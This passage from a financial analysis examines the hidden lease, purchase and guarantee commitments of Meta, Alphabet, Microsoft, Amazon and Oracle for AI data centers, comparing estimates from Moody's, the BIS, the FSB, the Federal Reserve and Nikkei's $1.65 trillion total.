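The equipment in a data center typically lasts four to six years, so when a short lease comes up for renewal, the tenant has to decide whether to fill the building with new equipment, which usually costs far more than the rent. For a building that will not open for two or three years, that decision could be seven or eight years away. Moody's accepted that a company could honestly be unsure what it would decide.

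That uncertainty can keep both the later rent and the guarantee out of a tenant's liabilities. Moody's interpreted "reasonably certain", the test for renewals, as a probability above 70%. A guarantee payment is "probable" only if the lease is likely to end and the building is likely to be worth less than the guaranteed amount.

If Meta were 60% likely to renew its lease on a Hyperion building, it would leave the later rent off its balance sheet because the likelihood is below 70%. It would also leave off the guarantee, because a 40% chance of leaving is not "probable". Yet Meta will have to either pay more rent or leave the building, in which case it might owe money on the guarantee.

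Moody's also found that a company could disclose a residual value guarantee once and then go years without telling investors how much it expected to pay. Gonzales and Drake wanted companies to report material changes in that estimate even when a payment was not probable, because a rising estimate would be an early sign of trouble.

They gave Meta's guarantee as their only example and did not estimate how much the five companies had guaranteed in total, so the $662 billion may be less than the cash the companies will eventually pay. The figure is also undiscounted, which makes it too high as a measure of future lease liabilities.

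Moody's said it would probably raise its figure for a company's debt if it thought the reported lease liability was too small, so an obligation kept off the balance sheet could still affect the company's credit rating.

Some bond investors were making similar adjustments. Anders Persson, who runs fixed income at the asset manager Nuveen, told Gerut that uncommenced leases were commitments the companies had to honor and that "we have to effectively view them as debt". He was not especially worried, though. Most of the companies that borrowed heavily in the dot-com boom had no free cash flow, and he thought the technology companies were being fairly prudent. Alphabet even sold a 100-year bond in February. But Alphabet and Meta had to pay 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more on new bonds than on their existing ones, according to an analysis by the asset manager Janus Henderson.

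### "Shadow borrowing"

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a bank and research center, discussed SPVs in its quarterly review on March 16. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reported that three BIS officials, Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, wrote the short box on the subject. The box, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026), covers borrowing both on and off the balance sheet.

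Hyperscalers added debt to their balance sheets by selling more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of them maturing in over five years. The price of insuring their bonds against default rose, especially for companies with lower ratings. The three officials attributed the increase to the number of bonds on sale and to doubts about whether the projects would pay off.

The officials described off-balance-sheet arrangements much like Hyperion, though the hyperscaler sometimes agrees to buy computing capacity or power instead of renting the building. They called this "shadow borrowing" and defined it as obligations "economically akin to debt" that are largely outside company balance sheets.

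"Shadow borrowing" is narrower than Nikkei's "hidden debt". It means that someone has lent money to build an asset and the technology company's payments repay the loan. An ordinary chip order does not count, because it need not involve any borrowing. The BIS officials did not estimate the total amount of shadow borrowing.

#### How a stalled project could spread losses

The three officials thought trouble could spread if SPVs struggled to refinance their loans, if private credit funds became less willing to lend, or if lenders called on guarantees. They gave no worked example, but the SPV described earlier, with $900 million of borrowing and $100 million of equity, shows how these events could be connected.

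If a data center is nearly finished but the local utility cannot supply enough power, the landlord cannot hand it over, so the lease does not start and the SPV receives no rent. If the SPV financed construction with a three-year loan, it has to find a new lender before the loan falls due. Private credit funds may have become more cautious by then, particularly if other data centers are also waiting for power. Banks that gave the SPV a credit line could be lending to a project with no income.

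If the SPV has to sell the site for $600 million, its investors lose their $100 million and its lenders lose $300 million. Some of those lenders may be insurers or pension funds. A guarantee from the technology company would protect the lenders, but the company would then have to pay, possibly on several projects at once.

The danger depends a lot on the type of loan. Beignet's bonds for Hyperion do not mature until 2049, so a delay would not force it to refinance in the next few years. Meta has also promised to start paying rent if the buildings are late. A developer with a short construction loan and no such promise would be in a much weaker position.

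In late June, the BIS also expressed concern about chipmakers and hyperscalers buying stakes in AI developers that then committed to buy chips or computing power, sometimes from those same investors, according to Quartz (2026). The BIS warned that companies often disclosed little about the terms and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

### Lending by private credit funds

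*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, BIS Bulletin 120, January 7, 2026) had already estimated one part of this lending. It found that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI companies, almost 8% of the funds' lending, up from less than 1%. Extrapolating from forecasts of AI investment, it projected that these loans could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

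Most of these loans were not for projects like Hyperion. The average loan was $169 million, with a maturity of 4.7 years, while Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion for more than two decades. Aldasoro and colleagues counted loans to companies that the data provider PitchBook classifies under AI, big data or cloud technology. Those categories include many software businesses and could easily miss an SPV that owns a building.

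Lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark rate, about the same as the 6.1 they charged other borrowers. Shareholders, meanwhile, valued AI companies as if they would earn exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much.

I don't think this follows as neatly as they suggest.

A lender gets back only its loan and interest, however well the company does, so a company with excellent prospects can still be an average credit risk. The loans also went mostly to smaller companies, and the high share prices were mostly those of the largest ones.

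Overall, the three economists thought the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". Spending on data centers and chip factories had reached about 1% of US GDP by mid-2025, similar in size to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the increase in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. They thought the damage could be worse this time if share prices also fell sharply, or if off-balance-sheet arrangements had hidden some of the borrowing.

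#### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* on May 6, 2026. It estimated that private credit totaled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion worldwide at the end of 2024. That estimate covers direct loans to medium-sized companies, so it probably leaves out much of the financing for hyperscalers' data centers.

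In a box on AI, the FSB repeated Morgan Stanley's projections for data-center spending, including the $800 billion expected from private credit. It also cited a figure from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that AI accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025, up from an average of 17% over the previous five years.

This is very different from the BIS estimate by Aldasoro and colleagues, which put AI's share of new private credit loans at about 4% in 2025. Counting deals instead of dollars would not explain the gap, because AI loans are larger than average and so make up a smaller share of deals than of dollars. The two sources must have defined AI lending or private credit very differently. The FSB cited the BIS work in the same box but did not reconcile the two figures.

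The FSB was more positive than the BIS about keeping data centers off the balance sheet. It listed this as a benefit for technology companies, and said investors could earn steady returns from long leases with creditworthy tenants. But it warned that a shortage of electricity could delay or cancel projects, and that developers might build more data centers than AI companies needed. Either could leave private lenders with large losses.

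Banks could lose money too, because they provide credit lines to private credit funds. National authorities reported about $220 billion of these credit lines to the FSB, and commercial data suggested the true amount could be more than twice as large. These figures cover private credit funds of all kinds, and the FSB did not say how much of the money supported AI.

The FSB also described two US companies that failed in late 2025, First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, which sold and financed used cars. Some companies that defaulted in that period had used off-balance-sheet financing, which made it hard for lenders to work out how much the companies owed. The hyperscalers are much easier to assess, since they publish their lease commitments every quarter and earn large profits. But an investor in a privately financed SPV may know less about the SPV's other lenders.

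### Bond sales and the central banks

The Bank of England was following AI borrowing before Moody's published its count. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), from December, cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. Companies would raise about half of that from outside, mostly by borrowing. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), from the Bank's committee that monitors risks to the UK financial system, noted that investors had been selling AI shares because of the growing need for debt and doubts about returns. It added that war in the Middle East could increase those concerns because data centers and their suppliers use a lot of energy.

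The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for May said the largest cloud companies with investment-grade ratings sold nearly $100 billion of bonds in the first quarter, and investors were eager to buy them. In July, the Bank of England (2026) said hyperscalers had sold more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Borrowing through data-center securitizations, in which a company sells bonds backed by rent or loans, also grew, from just over $10 billion worldwide in 2024 to more than $30 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Private Credit, Tech Issuance fuelled by AI, and Increasing Leverage* (2026).

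In March and April, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 20 people at banks, investment funds and other firms what could do the most harm to the US financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Half mentioned AI, compared with 30% of the 23 people asked the previous fall. Some worried that companies were increasingly borrowing to pay for AI, while others were more concerned about share prices or jobs. The sample is tiny, and the Federal Reserve stressed that these were not its own views.

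Its own assessment was calmer. It judged the risks from business and household debt to be moderate, and noted that this debt was at its lowest level relative to GDP since the early 2000s. But that measure counts bonds, loans, mortgages and other credit, not leases on unfinished data centers. A technology company could sign $100 billion of these leases without changing the measure, although loans to the developers might show up in it. The Federal Reserve looked at such commitments more closely in November.

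### What each organization measured

| Source | Date | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | January 2026 | Private credit loans to AI companies | Over $200 billion |
| Moody's | February 2026 | Uncommenced leases at the five companies | $662 billion |
| BIS | March 2026 | Hyperscalers' bond sales in 2025 | Over $100 billion |
| FSB | May 2026 | Projected private credit for data centers, 2025–2028 | $800 billion |
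| Federal Reserve | May 2026 | Large cloud companies' bond sales, first quarter of 2026 | Nearly $100 billion |

Only the Moody's figure measures what the technology companies had promised to pay. The BIS officials and the FSB described leases and guarantees but did not add them up, and the Federal Reserve's May figures were for borrowings. This is partly because a rating agency assesses whether a company can meet its obligations, while a central bank also needs to know which lenders will suffer if it can't. The notes to Oracle's accounts show how much rent it has promised to pay, but not which banks or insurers lent to its landlords.

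The BIS and the FSB agreed that AI spending had outgrown the technology companies' cash flow and that private credit was becoming more important. They agreed partly because they used the same sources. The FSB took its account of private credit loans from Bulletin 120 and its spending forecast from Morgan Stanley.

Purchase commitments were the largest gap. Moody's had counted leases but not the companies' orders for chips and servers, which Nikkei included in July.

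## How Nikkei arrived at $1.65 trillion, July 2026

With purchase commitments included, Nikkei's total was about two and a half times the $662 billion that Moody's had counted.

Yamada wrote that Nikkei had examined "recent financial statements and other materials" from the companies. He gave separate figures for two of them, about $420 billion for Meta and $273.3 billion for Oracle. Oracle's figure was for the end of May and was more than 30 times what it had been four years earlier. He warned that the total might soon rise, because the four companies besides Oracle were about to report their second-quarter results.

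He named undelivered equipment and unopened data centers as the off-balance-sheet items and said the data "includes some estimates", but he did not identify the estimates or show the calculation. Kam Leung of Finterm, who read the full article, could say only that it "appears to have added two broad categories".

The five companies declined to comment, according to Ted Green's *Exposé Reveals Big Tech is Hiding From Investors the True Amount* (2026). But Nikkei quoted Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying that its investments were "not speculative". Nikkei also reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had a backlog of $1.45 trillion in revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the companies have not yet earned, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*.

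### Rebuilding the total from company filings

Two days after Nikkei's article, Leung reproduced the total from the companies' SEC filings, using Finterm's software. He found $821.4 billion of uncommenced leases and $829.2 billion of commitments for purchases and construction. The unrounded figures add up to $1,650.7 billion.

This is an outsider's reconstruction, not Nikkei's published method, but it fits the details Nikkei published. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts for March 31, lists $182.88 billion of leases that have not yet begun and $237.67 billion of other commitments that Meta cannot cancel. These total $420.55 billion, and Nikkei's figure for Meta was about $420 billion.

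The other three companies' figures are also consistent with Nikkei's total. Subtracting Nikkei's amounts for Meta and Oracle from $1.65 trillion leaves about $957 billion for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. For *Hidden Debt* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), Michael Lebowitz, a portfolio manager at RIA Advisors, looked up the same two categories in those companies' filings. He found roughly $408 billion, $339 billion and $210 billion, which also add up to $957 billion.

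Leung's reconstruction matches the total, the figure for Meta and the eightfold growth. Leung and Lebowitz both knew the total in advance, so they could have tried different categories until they reached it, but the wrong categories would be unlikely to match the other two figures as well.

The "estimates" may refer to Microsoft's figure. Microsoft's quarterly filings give no total for purchase commitments, so Leung used the figure from its last annual report, for June 2025. Nikkei may have done the same and called the old figure an estimate.

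#### What the total leaves out

Lebowitz described joint ventures and SPVs as a third part of Nikkei's total, but the reconstruction has no separate amount for them. Meta's rent for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana should be among its uncommenced leases, but the $27.3 billion that Beignet Investor borrowed for the project is not in the total. Meta's guarantee of the campus's value, initially about $28 billion, also appears to be missing. Nikkei used Hyperion as an example and described the guarantee, so readers could easily assume the total included it.

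The $420 billion for Meta also leaves out some smaller obligations in the same note. Meta might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, depending on how much the provider can sell to other customers. In April it signed contracts that added about $24 billion to its commitments. It also has agreements to buy renewable energy for up to 25 years, but these set no minimum volume, so there is no fixed amount to count.

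Leung also does not count spending that a company has planned but not contracted for. But some planned spending is already under contract, so adding the $1.65 trillion to the companies' spending forecasts would count some money twice. For example, when Meta pays for a server it ordered last year, the payment is part of this year's capital spending.

### Eightfold growth

Leung found $206.3 billion in the same two categories for fiscal 2022. The $1,650.7 billion total is 8.0 times that amount, which matches Nikkei's claim of eightfold growth.

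The period of "four years" is less exact. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta end their fiscal years in December, so if Leung used their 2022 annual reports, their commitments grew over only three and a quarter years. An eightfold increase means growth of about 68% a year over four years, but about 90% a year over three and a quarter.

Leases grew faster than purchase commitments. Moody's counted $71 billion of uncommenced leases at the end of 2022, which would leave about $135 billion of Leung's 2022 total for purchase commitments. On those figures, leases rose nearly twelvefold and purchase commitments about sixfold. Moody's and Leung may have used slightly different dates for Microsoft and Oracle, so these multiples are approximate.

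The lease figure of $821.4 billion also looks reasonable beside Moody's $662 billion for the end of 2025. An increase of $159 billion in a few months is large, but uncommenced leases had grown by an average of $108 billion a quarter during 2025.

Oracle's commitments grew fastest but account for less than half of the total increase. If they rose more than 30-fold to $273.3 billion, they were no more than about $9 billion in 2022. The other four companies' commitments still grew almost sevenfold.

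### What the $1.35 trillion measures

Nikkei's figure of $1.35 trillion for "debt" on the balance sheets matches the five companies' total liabilities, so Nikkei almost certainly counted all liabilities as debt. By Leung's count, only $430.0 billion of that was borrowings. The rest includes many liabilities that few people would call debt.

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for March 31, shows what those things are:

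| Alphabet's liabilities, March 31, 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Long-term debt | 77.5 |
| Accrued expenses and other current liabilities | 63.0 |
| Accounts payable (mostly suppliers' bills) | 16.9 |
| Employees' pay and benefits | 13.9 |
| Long-term operating lease liabilities | 13.0 |
| Long-term income taxes | 12.5 |
| Revenue share owed to partners | 10.2 |
| Deferred revenue | 7.2 |
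| Other long-term liabilities | 11.0 |
| **Total liabilities** | **225.2** |

Long-term debt was about a third of Alphabet's total liabilities. For all five companies, borrowings were 32%.

The choice of comparison makes a large difference:

$1,650.7 billion ÷ $1,350.0 billion of total liabilities = 122%

$1,650.7 billion ÷ $430.0 billion of borrowings = 384%

Tom's Hardware put the 122% in its headline and called it a percentage of the companies' debt. Fortune (2026) also described the $1.35 trillion as debt.

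Nikkei's mistake was to describe the $1.35 trillion of total liabilities as debt. Comparing commitments with total liabilities is defensible in itself, since both are broad measures. Half of the $1.65 trillion consists of purchase commitments, and when a supplier delivers the goods, the buyer usually owes an ordinary bill, which is part of total liabilities but not of borrowings. At the end of March, for example, Alphabet had $24.1 billion of unpaid bills for property and equipment, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier.

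The 384% figure compares orders for servers, which a company may pay for from its income, with bonds and loans that it has to repay. Comparing the commitments with a much smaller number also makes them look more alarming. Moody's used a narrower and more consistent measure, comparing uncommenced leases with borrowings and leases already in use, and got 113% for the end of 2025.

Nikkei's figures for Meta contain the same mistake. Yamada wrote that Meta's $420 billion was nearly triple its recorded debt, which implies recorded debt of about $140 billion. But Meta's long-term debt was $58.7 billion at the end of 2025, so the $420 billion was about seven times that.

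Lebowitz repeated the $140 billion figure but did not use it in his ratios. He calculated that Meta's debt was 0.36 times its shareholders' equity, or 2.08 times with the $420 billion included. Those ratios imply equity of about $244 billion and debt of about $88 billion. The $88 billion probably includes leases that have already begun as well as bonds.

An earlier, unrelated Nikkei Asia report also gave a figure of $1.35 trillion, which according to Notebookcheck was the interest-bearing debt of the world's 1,300 largest technology companies. It would be surprising for five companies to owe as much as all 1,300 did then, even if the total has grown since.

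### Different dates and long contracts

The $1.65 trillion combines figures from different dates. The figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are from March 31, 2026, and Oracle's is from May 31. Microsoft's $196.6 billion of leases is from March 2026, but its $142.1 billion of purchase and construction commitments is from June 2025.

Some of the goods counted in Microsoft's June 2025 figure had probably arrived by the following March, but Microsoft would also have placed new orders that the figure does not include. Given how fast the companies' commitments were growing, the old figure was probably too low.

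Microsoft's uncommenced leases rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June, according to 9fin, a financial news service. Replacing Microsoft's March lease figure with the June one would add $132.5 billion, or 8%, to Nikkei's total for all five companies.

The payments also cover very different periods. Leung found terms of one to 30 years, and some companies gave no final year for their later payments. Meta's uncommenced leases will begin between 2026 and 2036 and can last up to 30 years, so Meta could still be paying rent in 2066.

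In its total, Nikkei counts a dollar due in 2066 the same as a dollar due next month. At 5% interest, a company would need to set aside only about 14 cents today to pay a dollar in 40 years.

Meta gives more detail about the timing of its purchase commitments. It expects to pay $42.25 billion of the $237.67 billion total during the rest of 2026 and $47.65 billion in 2027, with the other 62% due later. For a company that earns money every quarter, the amount due each year is a better measure of its ability to pay than the total.

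### What the companies could cancel

The total includes some contracts that do not oblige the company to pay the full price. According to Leung, some of the companies' figures include open purchase orders, and some contracts set a minimum quantity or allow the buyer to cancel for a fee. Other payments depend on delivery or on construction reaching a certain stage.

If a company can cancel a purchase for a fee, it may report only the fee. For example, a company that ordered $10 billion of equipment and could cancel for $1 billion might disclose only $1 billion while still expecting to spend $10 billion. For an ordinary open order, a company may instead report the full price even if it can cancel. The total could therefore be too low for some contracts and too high for others.

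Other contracts are very hard to get out of. Meta describes the whole $237.67 billion as non-cancelable. One purchase agreement required it to set aside $5 billion in money market funds, which it still owns but cannot use for anything else until it meets its obligations.

#### Purchases that have little to do with AI

Some of the contracts are not for AI. Meta's commitments include consumer hardware for Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division, but Meta does not disclose the amount. Leung's categories also include inventory and content. Alphabet had $7.7 billion of commitments to license content at the end of 2025, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies*.

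Content makes up about 2% of Alphabet's purchase and other commitments. Lebowitz also included a larger item in Alphabet's total, roughly $30 billion of "equity-derivative structures", which are financial contracts linked to shares, not orders for equipment.

Data centers and servers account for most of Meta's commitments and probably for most of the five companies' total. But a single data center can serve advertising, email and ordinary cloud customers as well as AI, and the filings do not divide the cost between them. The $1.65 trillion is therefore an upper limit on the AI share of these commitments, for which nobody has published a reliable figure.

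#### The same data center counted twice

Many of Meta's commitments are for cloud capacity, which means paying another company to use its computers. If that company is Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, Nikkei's total could include the same data center twice.

Suppose Oracle signs a $5 billion lease on an unfinished data center, and Meta agrees to pay Oracle $8 billion for computing power from it. The total for the five companies rises by $13 billion. Each company must keep its own promise, but the two deals commit the group to pay only $5 billion to outsiders. Meta's $8 billion would go to Oracle, which could use part of it to pay the rent.

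Meta's note does not name its cloud providers, so readers cannot tell from it how much double counting there is. Some of the capacity may come from companies outside the five, and those contracts would not cause double counting.

### What the leases would be worth on a balance sheet

In the earlier example of a 15-year lease discounted at 5%, the liability at handover was about 69% of the total rent. Applying the same ratio to all the uncommenced leases gives:

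$821.4 billion × 0.692 = about $568 billion

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The result depends heavily on how long the leases last:

| If every lease lasted | Liability at 5% |
|---|---|
| 4 years | $728 billion |
| 10 years | $634 billion |
| 15 years | $568 billion |
| 20 years | $512 billion |
| 30 years | $421 billion |

The interest rate matters too. For 15-year leases, the liability would be about $654 billion at 3% and $499 billion at 7%.

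The companies would add the amount gradually, because some buildings will open this year and others not until the 2030s. By the time the last leases begin, the companies will have paid part of the rent on the earlier ones. Their lease liabilities could still grow if they sign enough new leases in the meantime.

Discounting also weakens Nikkei's claim that the commitments exceeded the liabilities on the balance sheet. Discounting only the leases, to $568 billion, and leaving purchases at their full $829.2 billion lowers the total to about $1.40 trillion, slightly more than the $1.35 trillion in liabilities. If the purchase payments were due in 15 months on average, discounting them at 5% as well would bring the total just below $1.35 trillion. Meta's purchase payments are due later than that on average, and the other companies' may be too.

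The comparison with borrowings depends less on purchase commitments. Without them, $568 billion of lease liabilities would still be 132% of the five companies' $430 billion of borrowings.

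## What each of the five companies had promised to pay by mid-2026

Oracle had promised to pay less than Meta, Alphabet or Microsoft, but its commitments were 8.5 times the cash its business generated in a year. The multiple was 3.3 for Meta, 2.5 for Microsoft, 2.2 for Alphabet and 1.4 for Amazon.

The table below uses the filings that Nikkei could have consulted in July. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its staff, suppliers, rent, interest and taxes, but before buying buildings and equipment.

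| Billions of dollars | Uncommenced leases | Purchase commitments | Borrowings | Total liabilities | Annual revenue | Annual operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (March 31, 2026) | 182.9 | 237.7 | 58.7 | 151.6 | 225 | 129 |
| Alphabet (March 31, 2026) | 75.6 | 332.4 | 79.5 | 225.2 | 440 | 183 |
| Microsoft (March 2026; purchases June 2025) | 196.6 | 142.1 | about 40 | 498 with Oracle | 282 | 136 |
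| Oracle (May 31, 2026) | about 260 | about 13 | 129.5 | 498 with Microsoft | 67.4 | 32.0 |
| Amazon (March 31, 2026) | 106 | 104 | 122 | 474.7 | 726 | 148.5 |

Revenue and cash flow for Meta and Alphabet are four times their first-quarter figures. Amazon's revenue is also four times its first-quarter figure, but its cash flow is the actual total for the 12 months to March, because Amazon brings in much less cash in the first quarter than over the holidays. Microsoft's revenue and cash flow are for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, and Oracle's are for the year that ended in May 2026.

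The split of Oracle's commitments and the figure for Microsoft's borrowings come from subtracting the other companies' amounts from the five-company totals Leung calculated.

Nikkei gave separate totals only for Meta and Oracle, and some readers guessed the rest. The Wire, an Indian news site, put Amazon and Microsoft at roughly $350 billion each and Alphabet at $250 billion. Its Microsoft figure was close, but Amazon had committed $210 billion and Alphabet $408 billion.

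### Meta

Yamada called Meta's $420 billion nearly triple its recorded debt. He must have been comparing it with Meta's total liabilities, which were $151.6 billion at the end of March, according to its quarterly report. The exact figure, $420.55 billion, is 2.8 times that. Those liabilities included borrowings, taxes, suppliers' bills, other expenses and $28.0 billion for leases already in use.

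Meta signed most of these contracts within a year. The data site OpenCapital lists $35.3 billion of uncommenced leases for Meta in March 2025, and its *Purchase Obligation* page lists $30.1 billion of other commitments. The combined total rose more than sixfold over the next 12 months. Leases were $58.1 billion at the end of September 2025 and more than tripled in the following six months. Hyperion accounts for only about $12.3 billion of the leases.

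Meta can comfortably afford the payments due soon. It owes $42.25 billion on its purchase commitments in the last nine months of 2026, or about $14 billion a quarter, and its business generated $32.2 billion of cash in the first quarter. At that rate, the $47.65 billion due in 2027 is 37% of a year's cash flow. If the new leases last 15 years on average, they will add about $12 billion a year in payments once all the buildings are open.

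Meta also had $81.2 billion of cash and securities, more than its borrowings. Meta (2026) reported $12.4 billion of free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) for the first quarter. The company bought back no shares that quarter, compared with $12.8 billion a year earlier.

But Meta plans to spend much more than it has already promised. In April it raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion, according to ii's *Meta hurt by Iran and Russia* (2026). After the $19.8 billion it spent in the first quarter, that leaves $35 billion to $42 billion for each remaining quarter. Unless its cash flow grows, Meta will have to use its savings, borrow, or cut spending it hasn't yet contracted for.

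### Oracle

Oracle had promised to pay $273.3 billion, about $260 billion of it for leases that had not yet started and $13 billion for purchase commitments. Leases made up less than half of the total at Meta and less than a fifth at Alphabet.

Oracle's leases commit it for longer than server orders would, because a company that stops ordering servers works through its remaining orders in a few years, while a lease can run for 15. If Oracle's leases average 15 years, the rent will come to about $17 billion a year, more than half of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026.

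Oracle's purchase commitments are small partly because some customers pay for the chips. Oracle (2026) reported in June that customers had prepaid for, or would supply, $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts. This reduces how much money Oracle has to raise and how much it could lose on chips that go out of date, but Oracle would still owe the same rent if a customer left.

#### Dependence on OpenAI

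Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May, up from about $138 billion a year earlier. Press reports attribute roughly $300 billion of that to OpenAI, which would be nearly half. Neither company has confirmed the figure, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' close reading of Oracle's annual report. The two companies have jointly announced data centers under a program called Stargate, so there is no doubt that a very large contract exists.

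In June 2025, Oracle disclosed that it had signed a single cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. It did not name the customer. Its total revenue in fiscal 2026 was $67.4 billion.

Companies have to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue, and Oracle had none in fiscal 2026. But that rule covers past revenue, and most of the revenue from the big AI contracts is still to come. Oracle warns investors that some of its cloud services depend more heavily on a few large customers.

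It also warns that its data-center leases typically don't match its customer contracts in length or price. Suppose Oracle rents a data center for 15 years at $1 billion a year and sells the computing power to OpenAI for five years. When the contract ends, Oracle still owes $10 billion of rent. Unless OpenAI renews at a good price, Oracle has to find another customer for a building full of five-year-old equipment, or pay for new equipment as well as the rent.

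Outsiders can't tell how profitable the AI contracts are. Oracle reports its cloud and software businesses together, and their combined profit margin fell from 64% to 59% in two years. The cost of delivering the services rose 56% in fiscal 2026, while revenue rose 19%. Oracle's managers told investors that margins on the new types of contract were at least as good as on earlier ones, but did not publish supporting figures.

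#### Cash flow

Oracle generated $32.0 billion in cash from operations in fiscal 2026, 54% more than the year before, but spent $55.7 billion on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. The $32.0 billion included $4.6 billion that customers had paid so far in advance that accounting rules treat part of it as borrowing. Oracle had received no such payments in the previous two years.

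Oracle raised $54.4 billion during the year, mostly from bonds and loans, and ended with $20.5 billion more cash than it started with. Its borrowings grew from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. Most of that debt, $90.3 billion, falls due after fiscal 2031.

Investors were still willing to lend. Oracle announced in February that it would raise up to $50 billion, and Oracle later reported that it had raised $30 billion within days and received far more orders than it needed. But it had to pay more than it had five months earlier:

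| Length of Oracle's bonds | Interest rate, September 2025 | Interest rate, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5.875% | 6.55% |
| 30 years | 5.95% | 6.70% |
| 40 years | 6.10% | 6.85% |

Part of the increase may reflect higher interest rates for all borrowers. Oracle will still be paying the increase on its longest bonds in 2066.

Oracle told investors to expect about $70 billion of capital spending in fiscal 2027, not counting another $20 billion to $25 billion that customers would prepay. It planned to raise about $40 billion, so the other $30 billion would have to come from its operations or savings. Oracle said it did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026, and by September it had raised $20 billion by selling shares. Oracle doesn't have to repay that money, but existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company.

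Oracle has a steady source of income from supporting software its customers already use. They paid it $19.8 billion for this in fiscal 2026, about the same as in each of the previous two years. Oracle forecast total revenue of $90 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase of about a third. If the new data centers open on time and customers pay, the rent will be much easier to afford than it appears when compared with last year's cash flow.

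#### Credit rating

In February, Moody's rated Oracle Baa2, two steps above junk. Michael Lebowitz of RIA Advisors wrote in a guest article for Advisor Perspectives that by August, Oracle's bonds were trading like junk bonds despite its investment-grade rating.

He also looked at credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company fails to repay its lenders. The annual cost of insuring Oracle's bonds for five years had risen from less than 0.5% of the amount insured to about 2%.

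Lebowitz calculated that Oracle's debt was about four times its shareholders' equity, or more than ten times with off-balance-sheet commitments included. The ratios are high partly because Oracle has little equity. The second ratio implies equity of less than about $40 billion, compared with $244 billion at Meta.

### Microsoft

As of March 2026, Microsoft had $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centers, up from $92.7 billion in June 2025. Of the five companies, only Oracle had more.

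Its other $142.1 billion, from June 2025, consisted of about $110 billion of purchase commitments and $32 billion of construction contracts.

Microsoft could repay its borrowings of about $40 billion with less than four months of operating cash flow. Oracle would need four years of operating cash flow at its fiscal 2026 rate to repay its own, with nothing left for new data centers. Microsoft is also one of only two companies with the top credit rating, AAA. Lebowitz calculated that Microsoft's debt and off-balance-sheet commitments together roughly equaled its shareholders' equity.

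Microsoft's next annual report, for the year ending June 2026, showed a larger total of promised payments, about a third of which was due within a year, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns*.

### Alphabet

Alphabet had the smallest total of the five companies for leases that had not yet begun, at $75.6 billion, and the largest for purchase commitments, at $332.4 billion. The leases begin between 2026 and 2031, and most last between one and 25 years.

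Alphabet expected to pay $138.0 billion of the purchase commitments within a year, about three-quarters of its annual operating cash flow at the first-quarter rate. It also had $126.8 billion of cash and securities.

#### AI equipment, energy and content

Contracts with more than a year left to run made up $232.7 billion of the purchase commitments. Most of that was under long-term supply agreements, which reserve factories' future output of computing equipment and other goods. The other $99.7 billion probably consisted mostly of ordinary purchase orders for delivery within a year.

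Alphabet's long-term contracts also cover electricity and a small amount of content, such as video. Alphabet gave no amount for energy, but its energy contracts last up to 20 years, and payments run until 2047. Most require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. Alphabet expects to pay for the supply agreements and content generally by 2030, so a large part of its commitments will end much sooner than Oracle's leases.

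Even the supply agreements are not all for AI. They cover "technical infrastructure and inventory", and inventory could include phones and other devices that Alphabet sells.

The $332.4 billion included only the minimum quantities and prices in contracts where these can vary, so Alphabet could end up paying more. By September, according to the comparison of company filings described earlier, Alphabet was counting the maximum instead, so its later totals are not directly comparable with this one.

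#### Promises outside Nikkei's total

Alphabet had also agreed to backstop up to $28.4 billion of other companies' data-center payments, compared with $16.9 billion three months earlier. These promises last up to 15 years. If one of the companies defaults, Alphabet can take over its lease and use the building itself or rent it to someone else.

Alphabet recorded a liability of only $339 million for these backstops, about 1% of the maximum, because it would pay only after a default.

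Three other promises were also outside the total:

- Alphabet guaranteed up to $9.0 billion of payments for power equipment.
- It agreed to provide up to $33.3 billion of further backstops for data centers and energy supply, and signed $15.3 billion of these in April.
- It promised to invest $10 billion in a private company that it did not name, and up to $30 billion more if the company meets certain targets by 2030.

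Nikkei's total almost certainly leaves out the $30 billion investment. Alphabet lists it separately, and the company's leases and purchase commitments come to $408.0 billion without it. Lebowitz, however, described the investment as part of Alphabet's $408 billion.

#### Ability to pay

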